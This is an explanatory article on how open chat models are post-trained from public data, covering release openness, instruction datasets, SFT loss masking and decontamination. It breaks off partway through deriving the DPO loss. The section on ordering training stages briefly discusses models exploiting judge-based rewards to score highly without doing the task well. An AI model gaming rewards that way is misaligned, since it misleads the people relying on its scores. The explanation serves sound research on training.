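# Open chat models: how they are trained from public data, and whether they should be released

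## What an open chat model is and which of its parts are released

An open chat model is a conversational AI system that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and change. Like ChatGPT, it answers questions and follows instructions. The download consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Some developers publish little besides the weights, while a few also publish the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training.

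Developers build a chat model in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model, which can only predict the next piece of a text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Pretraining takes most of the computing power, so many open groups download a base model that someone else has published and do only the post-training themselves, largely with public data.

### From completing text to answering questions

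A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until these probabilities fit real text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens of it. This objective doesn't measure whether the text is helpful. After a question on the web, a good prediction is often an answer, but it can also be a second question, as in an exam paper, or a complaint that someone has asked this before.

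In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the researcher Lambert gives two models the same prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then turns to John McCain's seat in the Senate. It names the right president but keeps going from one office-holder to the next. Tülu 3 405B is the same base model after post-training by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. It responds with "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

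The base model evidently had the knowledge already, and post-training changed the form. Some researchers generalized from cases like this one, and their conclusion now looks too strong. Lambert quotes *LIMA*, a well-known 2023 paper, for the view that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which format to use. But *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon model's scores before and after each stage of post-training, and a single stage of practice at following instructions raised its score on Multi-Challenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 31.1 to 55.8. The gain may be new ability or better use of old ability, but it matters either way to someone deciding whether to release the finished assistant.

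Base and chat models have also become more alike since Llama 3.1. Developers now mix example instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of base training, so a recent base model is often more flexible than the one in Lambert's example.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

With a closed model, none of this can be downloaded. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which customers use through the developer's interface and pay for by the token, and which nobody outside can host. The developer pays for the hardware and can monitor use, block an account, or replace the model with another version.

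DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a preview in two sizes on April 24, 2026. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used to produce each token. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights. An official version of V4-Pro has since replaced the preview, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA. DeepSeek offers each size as both a base model and a finished chat model under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. People who use V4 through DeepSeek's own service must accept separate terms of service.

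DeepSeek describes V4's training data but has not released it, so nobody else can search it. In its documentation, DeepSeek (2026) says that it pretrains on public internet data and data licensed from third parties. For the later phase, it describes question-and-answer pairs that its research team produces, a small portion of which may be based on what users typed. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and lists some broad types of data, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. DeepSeek calls V4 open-source, but open-weight is the more exact term.

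A hospital or a law firm can run DeepSeek's V4 on its own machines and send no data to anyone. A researcher can keep using the same version for years, which no closed model guarantees. A company can fine-tune the chat model (train it a little further on its own examples) and sell the result. Because the base model is also released, a group that dislikes DeepSeek's post-training can replace it with its own. But no one outside DeepSeek can check whether the questions in a test were also in the training data, or rebuild the model without some of that data.

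Those last two are possible with Olmo 3, a family of much smaller models (7 and 32 billion weights) from the Allen Institute. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) argue that a release should cover the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, saved version, piece of data and dependency that went into the model. They published their pretraining mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens, the pool of 9 trillion they drew it from, and the datasets for each stage of post-training.

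| Part | Use to an outsider | DeepSeek V4 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model and change it | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier versions | Study the training, or restart it partway | The base models | Versions from every stage |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from | Described by category | Published in full |
| Code | Run the model or repeat its training | For running it and formatting messages | For training, data processing and evaluation |
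| Training logs | Compare a new run with the original | Not offered | Published |

Open data has already mattered for research on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Many experiments start from open-weight models whose training data is secret, and in some of them meaningless rewards improved the model about as much as correct ones did. Ettinger and colleagues say a likely cause is that the base model had already been trained on the test questions, but outsiders have trouble proving this when the data is secret. The Allen Institute therefore trained a separate variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, after removing practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training data.

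Few models are fully open. Ettinger and colleagues compare their Olmo base models with three others: Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus, and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project.

Whether someone can use a released model depends on whether they have the hardware, skill and documentation to run it. Solaiman and colleagues call this access, and distinguish it from release, which means that a part is available. They estimated in early 2025 that the graphics processors needed to run DeepSeek's earlier V3 cost at least $256,000, not including servers. V4-Pro is more than twice as large. Its weights fill about 800 gigabytes, even with most of them stored in four bits each, so holding them takes six of the 141-gigabyte processors in that estimate. Most people who use such a model rent machines by the hour or go through a hosting company. Some small models run on a personal computer, such as an 8-billion-weight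 model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs).

Olmo 3 is fully open, so anyone may retrain it from scratch, but the original run of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors. Post-training took only about nine of those days, so an outside group is far more likely to redo that part.

### History: how the open recipes developed

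Open groups rebuilt, piece by piece, a training method that came from OpenAI, a closed developer. OpenAI described the method in March 2022, when it presented InstructGPT, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats its three steps as the classic recipe. OpenAI first trained the model on demonstrations that people had written. It then trained a reward model, which scores answers, on human comparisons between outputs. Last, it used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers with high scores.

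Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023, covered only the demonstrations, which an OpenAI model wrote. It showed that a small academic team could turn a base model into a passable assistant for very little money. Vicuna followed within weeks and was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, which gave it longer exchanges to learn from. In April, OpenAssistant released conversations that volunteers had written and ranked, a slower method that gave the public human data that did not come from a commercial model.

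Zephyr, which Hugging Face released later in 2023, made preference training practical for small groups. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. Zephyr and its contemporaries did well on chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) addressed that gap. They trained their models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a method they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's result is right. (They count four stages because they include prompt curation.) They also published the data, the code and the model saved after each training stage. By their count, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between answers,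 had publicly released post-training data as of November 20, 2024.

The Tülu 3 paper calls the model fully open, which is true of its post-training, but the model is built on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta never published. For OLMo 2, also from November 2024, the Allen Institute applied the same three stages to a base model whose data is public as well. In Olmo 3, released in 2025, Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning to programming and general chat, and trained one version to write out its reasoning before it answers.

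Rufus-Air, from September 2026, is a recipe for a time when people expect models to act as agents, using tools and working through long tasks. Chang and colleagues start from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Chinese open-weight base model, and take it through eight stages built largely on public data. They commissioned no new human annotation. Three of the stages train the model to use tools, write software inside a real code base and search the web.

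### The order of the stages

Most of these recipes follow the same order. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model first learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Preference training then moves it towards the better of two answers. Finally, the model is trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where it receives a reward for the result it produces.

There is good reason to do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes, and a checking program has to be able to find the answer in the output. Chang and colleagues therefore want a model to have a stable answer format and broad coverage of subjects before reinforcement learning begins.

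The order of training stages after SFT is less settled. Rufus-Air trains on preferences last. Its makers rank rewards by how easily a model can exploit them, which means getting a high score without doing the task well. Checked answers in mathematics and programming are hard to exploit, so those stages run early. A judge's preference between two open-ended answers is easier to exploit, and putting it last leaves less training time in which the model can exploit it. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement. Instruction following also relies on a judge, but it comes fourth of the eight stages because the model was already close to doing it well and the makers saw no serious exploitation.

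In a long series of training stages, every stage changes the same weights, so a later stage can undo the gains from an earlier one. This damage was slight in Rufus-Air. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 67.8 percent after the stage that trained for it to 65.6 percent at the end of the pipeline.

Several developers in 2026 replace the series with separate specialists, one for mathematics, another for programming and so on, which they then combine. Lambert and Timbers trace the pattern to MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026 and find it on a larger scale in DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, each with more than ten specialists. They give three reasons. First, reinforcement learning became expensive, and when mathematics, programming and tool use are mixed in one run, gains in one skill eventually weaken another. Second, specialists are cheap to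 make, and separate teams can work on them in parallel. Third, the technique for combining them had matured.

The combining step does not average the weights. DeepSeek trains one further model, the student, to match its specialists by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the student's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_{E_i}$ for those of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight the developers give that specialist. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The student generates its own attempt at a task, and at each token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem or the programming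 specialist for code. Because the attempts are the student's own, training corrects mistakes the student actually makes. This method is called on-policy distillation. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage that the company had used for its previous model.

It is not yet the norm. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also from January 2026, follows SFT with a single joint run of reinforcement learning on text and images. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 trains three specialists but combines them by ordinary SFT on their written reasoning, then adds a final round of reinforcement learning.

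When a developer trains specialist models and merges them into a chat model, it can also publish or withhold the specialists. The Allen Institute released the model produced by each stage of Tülu 3's training, so outsiders can measure what each stage contributed. DeepSeek released its base models and merged chat models, but not the ten or so specialists in between.

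## Public instruction data and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs examples that pair a prompt with an answer worth copying. People can write both. The logs of a public chatbot contain real prompts and the chatbot's replies. A language model can also invent prompts, and a stronger model can answer prompts from any source. Open recipes now combine all of these sources, with many prompts still written by people but most answers generated by models.

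### Examples that people write

OpenAssistant split the writing of conversations into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others answered it as the assistant, and others continued the conversation or ranked competing answers. More than 13,500 people took part. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

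Of the collection's 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consist only of an opening prompt, and just 10,968 reached their full length and passed moderation. Volunteers liked writing prompts and submitted so many that the organizers ran a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Answers took thought and often research, so the website awarded extra points for them. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) keeps 22,079 English prompts from the same messages after removing duplicates.

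The volunteers were also an unusual group. English dominates because the project grew out of English-speaking programming circles, and Spanish comes next because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning publicized it. A few contributors supplied a large part of the text. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey that Kilcher and colleagues ran through the project's chat channel, 89.1 percent were men, and the median age was 26. A model trained on the volunteers' answers learns what people like them consider a good reply.

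Aya, a project of the research arm of the company Cohere, tried to address the shortage of languages in public instruction data. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports a year of work with fluent speakers, in which 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up and produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages. About 2 percent of the set is in English, compared with all of Alpaca and about 90 percent of the data Meta used to tune Llama 2. Contributors wrote new examples, corrected old ones and rated each other's work.

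That comes to about 68 examples per registered person. *Aya Model* (2024), the companion paper on the model Cohere trained, describes this kind of data as far more expensive to collect than the automatic alternatives. Contributions were also uneven across languages, with 58.8 percent going to Asian languages and 27.4 percent to African languages. The organizers had planned for 101 languages, but some never attracted enough writers. Wolof was not on the original list and was added because its speakers contributed enough examples.

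To broaden coverage, Singh and colleagues also applied templates and machine translation to existing datasets, which produced 513 million examples in 114 languages. Machine translation takes little human effort, but it introduces errors and keeps the cultural setting of the original, so a question about American tax forms still concerns American taxes when translated into Yoruba.

One clear advantage of human-written data is that the contributors knew they were writing for publication, and both projects released their data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

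### Logged conversations

Chatbot logs record what people actually ask, which volunteers writing for a dataset have to guess. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots online in April 2023 that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free and without an account if they agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. After a little over a year, the collection held 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, from 204,736 IP addresses.

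The average user message is 296 tokens long, far longer than in datasets whose prompts were written for the purpose (33 in OpenAssistant and 20 in Alpaca), partly because people paste in documents and code. The raw logs also work as training data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on an early portion of them and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. The model scored 6.35, slightly above Meta's own chat version of the same model (6.26) and well below GPT-3.5 (7.94), which had written many of the answers the model was trained on.

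Free and anonymous access attracts certain kinds of users. Creative writing made up 61.9 percent of a sample of English conversations, and automatic filters flagged more than 10 percent of user messages as toxic, most of them for sexual content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some users may have had little money, lived where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to test what the model would write. A later edition of the logs runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part before September 2024, because huge spikes in traffic after that date do not look like conversation.

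Privacy is the harder problem. Users consented twice before they could chat, and Zhao and colleagues ran software over the logs to remove personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a different detector on a sample of the processed logs, and it flagged personal information in over 70 percent of queries. Almost 15 percent touched on a sensitive topic that such detectors do not check for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

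The 70 percent figure overstates the harm, since the detector also counts fictional characters and company names, and sometimes mistakes code for web addresses. But some leaks are serious. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a real passport number, access keys for online services such as Telegram, and private emails about named coworkers. Only the people who pasted those emails had consented to publication.

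A dataset's makers can't fully undo the release of personal information. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that WildChat's makers took steps to remove leftover personal information after researchers warned them about it. Copies of the earlier release may still exist. ShareLM, a browser extension that collects chats for a public dataset, lets contributors withdraw their conversations at any time. However, its terms, reprinted in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), state that someone has very likely already saved an old version.

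### Prompts that models invent

A group that wants more prompts than people will write, or prompts for one particular skill, can have a model generate them. Wang, Kordi and colleagues worked out the method in *Self-Instruct* (2022). They started a pool with 175 tasks written by hand. They repeatedly showed GPT-3, at that time a plain base model, eight instructions from the pool (six written by people and two by GPT-3) and had it continue the list. GPT-3 also wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, the researchers had it pick the label first and then write an input to fit, because otherwise nearly all the inputs fell under one label. A new instruction entered the pool only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already there.

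The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples of them. One of the researchers checked 200 at random and found that 92 percent of the instructions described a sensible task, but only 58 percent of the outputs were acceptable and only 54 percent of the examples had no faults.

Training on these examples still improved GPT-3. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, scored by how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, it rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private human data, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues note that before this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. Even an example with a wrong answer can teach a model to address the question and then stop.

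The other weakness is that a model left to invent prompts keeps producing similar ones. Later groups therefore gave the model a persona, a one-line description of an imaginary person, and asked what that person might want to know. Lambert and colleagues used personas to generate Tülu 3's new prompts for mathematics, Python and precise instruction following (requests with exact conditions, such as a word limit).

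Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan tested the idea in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (2025) by comparing two sets of persona prompts with two sets written by people. The persona prompts were less varied on all five measures of repetition the study used. One measure is how far a file shrinks under compression, since repetitive text shrinks more. Tülu 3's instruction-following prompts shrank to less than a third of their size, and the human-written sets to about two-fifths. In a separate test on answers, a detailed persona added hardly more variety than its first few words, such as "a PR manager".

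The result weakens the main reason for using personas, although those measures reflect wording much more than meaning, and prompts full of exact conditions are bound to share phrases. *FineInstructions* (2026) instead turns existing queries into reusable templates and matches each template to a suitable pretraining document. The document supplies the content of the answer, so most of the text is human-written. A judge model discards weak pairs.

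### Answers from teacher models

A teacher model can answer any of these prompts and write out its reasoning at a length few human writers would attempt. Most open groups now use open-weight teachers. Two of the most common, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek's R1, print their full working before the answer. A single problem can therefore yield many different worked solutions at little cost.

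A student model trained to copy a teacher also picks up the teacher's mistakes and habits. A program can filter out wrong answers in mathematics or code, but nobody has an equivalent check for advice or explanation. Some inherited traits are easy to notice, such as a student identifying itself as another company's product or switching to the teacher's language, but a political slant is harder to detect.

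Licences are also a difficulty, because a dataset can be derived from sources that have their own terms. Chang and colleagues list the terms of the 17 public datasets used for Rufus-Air's SFT. Sixteen allow commercial use. The other, made from the outputs of the model AM-Thinking-v1, is for research only, although the model itself is free for commercial use. Another dataset has an Apache 2.0 licence but derives from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. The Apache licence does not settle what OpenAI's terms allow, which is part of a wider legal dispute over distillation.

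Releasing a chat model gives the public both a model to use and a way to produce training examples. Chang and colleagues did not run a teacher model of their own, but much of their training data came from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi-K2, several Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are finished assistants that had already been released.

### How the Allen Institute built Dolci Think SFT

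Dolci Think SFT is the SFT dataset for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The version for the 7-billion-weight model has 2,268,468 examples, and the one for the larger model is almost the same. By subject, they divide as follows:

| Subject | Examples | Share | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% | Mostly QwQ-32B |
| Programming | 669,354 | 30% | Mostly QwQ-32B |
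| Precise instruction following | 358,915 | 16% | QwQ-32B |
| Many languages (Aya) | 98,597 | 4% | DeepSeek R1 |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Tables, and questions about Olmo itself | 5,271 | 0.2% | Mostly DeepSeek R1 |

Ettinger and colleagues took most prompts from other open projects. The largest block, 752,997 mathematics examples, comes from the OpenThoughts3 dataset and repeats each problem sixteen times with different solutions, so it covers only about 47,000 problems. When a solution had been cut off at the length limit, the team had QwQ-32B write a new one with twice the limit and discarded any that were still unfinished. For a large set of Python tasks, QwQ-32B wrote up to sixteen programs per prompt. OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases, and the team kept the programs that passed. It filtered the data for precise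 instruction following the same way, using programs that check each condition.

WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya supplied 188,451 of Olmo 3 Think's prompts, about 8 percent of the total. The team discarded the original answers and had DeepSeek R1 write new ones that included reasoning. Aya's and OpenAssistant's volunteers therefore contributed mainly questions to the model.

**Filtering.** The team removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, unfinished reasoning, or heavy repetition. It also removed answers that named other developers, and reasoning with many Chinese characters or Chinese political values, which reflected the teacher models' Chinese origin. Another 290 examples identify the model as Olmo. From WildChat, the team removed requests that a text model can't meet, such as drawing a picture, and some of the simple greetings. Ettinger and colleagues say this improved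 the model's behaviour, but their evidence is informal because it comes from trying the model on their own set of questions.

**Mixing.** To see what each source contributes, the team fine-tuned a model on a base mix of 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples. It then trained other models on either the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one other source, or the base mix with its programming examples swapped for others. The table gives the average over nine tests and the scores on three of them: IFEval, which checks whether responses meet exact conditions; MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; and HumanEval, which has short programming tasks.

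| Training data | Average | IFEval | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.7 | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Plus safety examples | 40.9 | 40.9 | 53.8 | 31.7 |
| Plus Aya | 41.9 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 30.5 |
| Plus WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 | 28.7 |
| Plus persona instruction following | 45.9 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 25.0 |
| Plus SYNTHETIC-2 (checked reasoning problems) | 47.3 | 53.4 | 66.5 | 39.6 |
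| Code swapped for NVIDIA's Nemotron set | 34.5 | 26.6 | 48.6 | 22.6 |
| Code swapped for Dolci's Python set | 36.9 | 29.4 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

The persona data raised the average from 39.2 to 45.9, and IFEval accounts for more than half of that rise. This is unsurprising, since the persona prompts set the sort of conditions that IFEval checks. It also shows that a model can learn a narrow skill very well from repetitive prompts. The average rose even though the score on HumanEval, which tests programming, fell by ten points.

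The test has other limits. Most of the enlarged mixes had up to twice as many examples as the base mix, so quantity alone may explain some of the gains. The team also used an earlier OLMo 2 model, which may respond differently from Olmo 3. The rule for keeping data was lenient, since the team kept at least part of any dataset that helped on at least one test. Nemotron's code data lowered both programming scores and clearly improved only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by two points. GPQA is the noisiest test in the team's suite, with scores that typically vary by about 1.5 points between runs. The final dataset contains 113,777 of the Nemotron code examples.

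**Decontamination** removes test questions from the training data, because a high score on a question the model was trained on may only reflect memory. The usual method compares runs of eight consecutive words or symbols, called 8-grams. Ettinger and colleagues used the toolkit from Tülu 3 and removed a training example when it contained at least half of the 8-grams in a test question. They made exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which match by accident.

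Chang and colleagues used a similar rule for Rufus-Air and report the results in more detail. Their main screen removed 3,529 of nine million examples, of which 3,321 came from one synthetic dataset and overlapped with a single test of command-line work. It also raised 11,874 false alarms for SWE-bench, caused by boilerplate testing code. For mathematics and science, they also used a model to find passages that were similar in meaning to a test question but worded differently, then checked the closest matches by hand. This confirmed 42 contaminated pairs, in addition to 26 that a more thorough word match had found. Most of the 68 were exact or lightly reformatted copies of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

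Those 42 cases suggest how much a word-matching screen can miss. None of this screening helps if the base model was pretrained on the test questions, or if a teacher model was trained on them and passed on what it learned.

### The loss: counting only the assistant's words

SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, prediction of the next token, with one change. The training software marks which tokens the assistant wrote and ignores its errors on all the others. For a conversation of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

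$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the token that comes next. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the assistant wrote that token and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which raises the probability of the assistant's tokens.

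In a two-turn chat, the user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the assistant replies "Canberra". The user then asks "How many people live there?" and the assistant replies "About half a million". If each word or question mark is one token and each reply ends with a special stop token, the 13 tokens in the questions get a mask of 0 and the 7 tokens in the replies get a mask of 1.

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and the stop token after it 0.8. For the second reply, it gives the four words 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the stop token 0.8. The negative logarithms of these seven probabilities add up to 3.88, so the average loss is 0.55. The word "half", at 0.2, contributes the most to the loss, so training adjusts the model most to make that word more likely. If the loss covered all 20 tokens, most of the training signal would go into imitating the user.

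The questions still matter as context, because the model could not predict "half a million" without linking "there" to Canberra. Because the stop token counts toward the loss, the model learns to end its answer, which GPT-3 could not do without fine-tuning. One weakness is that while learning the second reply, the model is always given the correct first reply, never a mistaken one of its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from its errors.

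Real pipelines need more rules than this. Chang and colleagues also mask system messages (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant) and the results that tools return. When the assistant reasons and uses tools over several steps, they split the conversation into one example per finished response. Each example includes the earlier turns, but without the assistant's private reasoning from those turns.

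Because the loss averages over tokens, long answers outweigh short ones. In the Rufus-Air data, mathematics and software-engineering tasks make up 18.8 percent of the examples but 49.1 percent of the tokens that count toward the loss. General tool use makes up 39.6 percent of the examples but only 14.2 percent of those tokens. A group that balances its mix by counting examples may be training on a very different mix from the one it intended.

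### Nine million examples: the Rufus-Air run

Chang and colleagues took 9.01 million examples from the 17 public datasets, about four times as many as Dolci Think SFT has. The examples contain 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion count towards the loss after masking. Chang and colleagues went through the data three times on 512 processors.

The loss started at 0.84 and fell to 0.42 by the end of the first pass. It then dropped in a step each time the data began to repeat, to 0.38 after the second pass and 0.34 after the third. The model's typical probability for the right token rose from 43 percent at the start to 66 percent after the first pass and 71 percent after the third. But scores on two mathematics competitions, GPQA, IFEval and a harder instruction test called IFBench levelled off during the first pass and then varied only within the noise. A falling loss on repeated data probably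 reflects growing familiarity with those particular answers more than growing skill.

Chang and colleagues therefore kept a version from about 1.6 passes into training and discarded the rest of the run. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports the best result at about 1.5 passes on different data. The Allen Institute stopped at two passes to avoid overfitting, then averaged the weights of two versions trained with different learning rates. Rufus-Air's scores were flat, but none of the five tests that Chang and colleagues tracked covers tool use or open-ended chat. Those two categories together supply more than half of the examples, and extra passes might still have improved the model in those areas.

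The version they kept was already strong. The natural comparison is GLM-4.5-Air, the chat model that the base model's developer built from it with training that included reinforcement learning.

| Test | Rufus-Air after SFT only | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| IFEval | 88.3 | 83.0 |
| IFBench | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| GPQA | 68.2 | 73.9 |

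Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, and repeated runs on AIME 2025 differed by up to 4.6 points, so the lead in mathematics is less certain than the lead on IFBench. Still, an outside group using only public examples roughly matched or passed the developer's own assistant on four of these five tests.

### What imitation can teach

In 2023 many researchers believed that post-training mostly teaches format. This view came from LIMA, which fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight Llama model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43 percent of comparisons. The researchers reasoned that if 1,000 examples were enough to do this, the knowledge must already have been in the base model.

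In the second influential paper of that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first, but on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT except on tasks the training data covered closely. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Adding more imitation data of the same broad kind did little, while using a larger base model helped a good deal.

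Chang and colleagues take the opposite position, that SFT builds capability. The strongest evidence is in mathematics, where none of the seven reinforcement learning stages that followed SFT in their pipeline raised AIME scores above the level SFT had reached. Any improvement from post-training in the model's competition mathematics therefore came from imitation during SFT.

Differences in what the students copied explain much of the conflict. The ChatGPT answers of 2023 mostly gave conclusions, and a small model can copy the form of a conclusion without being able to reach it. The newer data includes the intermediate steps, often over thousands of tokens, and a program has checked part of it. Each step is small enough for the student to learn. The newer datasets also cover the tested skills very heavily, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation works under that condition. GPQA,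 the one test in the table where Rufus-Air fell behind after SFT, depends more than the others on knowing scientific facts.

The evidence that SFT builds ability is incomplete. Chang and colleagues don't report the base model's score, so it is unclear how much of the 90.8 on AIME came from SFT. They also say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons.

Some gains elsewhere fit LIMA's view better. In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 improved greatly after training on its own output, which can hardly have taught it facts it lacked. In the Olmo 3 mixing test, examples about word limits and formatting raised the MMLU exam score by nearly twelve points, even though they contain little law or medicine. Many of the answers were probably already in the model, and training got it to give them in a form the grading program could read.

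Fine-tuning on a small amount of data, even flawed data, therefore seems to get a model to use what it already knows. Training on large amounts of worked reasoning can also make it better at the kinds of problems the data covers, although experiments so far don't clearly show whether it gains new skills or starts using ones it learned in pretraining. A better base model is still a more reliable way to fill in missing facts.

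Even good worked reasoning stops helping at some point. After Olmo 3 Think had been through SFT, Ettinger and colleagues trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model on most of their tests, and its performance fell. They conclude that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by copying. A clash between Qwen3's style and that of the earlier teacher models could also have contributed. The same answers did help when the team paired each one with a worse answer and trained the model to prefer the better one.

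## Preference training: learning from better and worse answers

SFT shows a model one answer to each prompt and never an answer to avoid. Suppose the prompt asks how many people live in Canberra and the example answer is "About half a million". The loss falls when "half" becomes more likely after "About", at the expense of every other word. It penalizes "five" and "450,000" equally, although "About five million" is fluent but wrong by a factor of ten, and "About 450,000" would be fine. SFT therefore gives the model no direct information about which departures from the example matter.

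Preference training adds comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that these judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers, since a person can recognize a better summary without being able to write it. They introduced DPO, the method most open recipes use for this stage.

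### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two answers shows which one won but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, fills the gap with an assumption. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one,

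$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, and the derivation below depends on this.

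The model also assumes a single scale for all judges. If half the judges always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones, the best fit gives both kinds the same score, just as it would if every judge were indifferent.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO pursues the same goal as the reward model and reinforcement learning of the InstructGPT recipe, but in one step. The goal is a model $\pi$ whose answers earn high rewards but which stays close to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that SFT produced:

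$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

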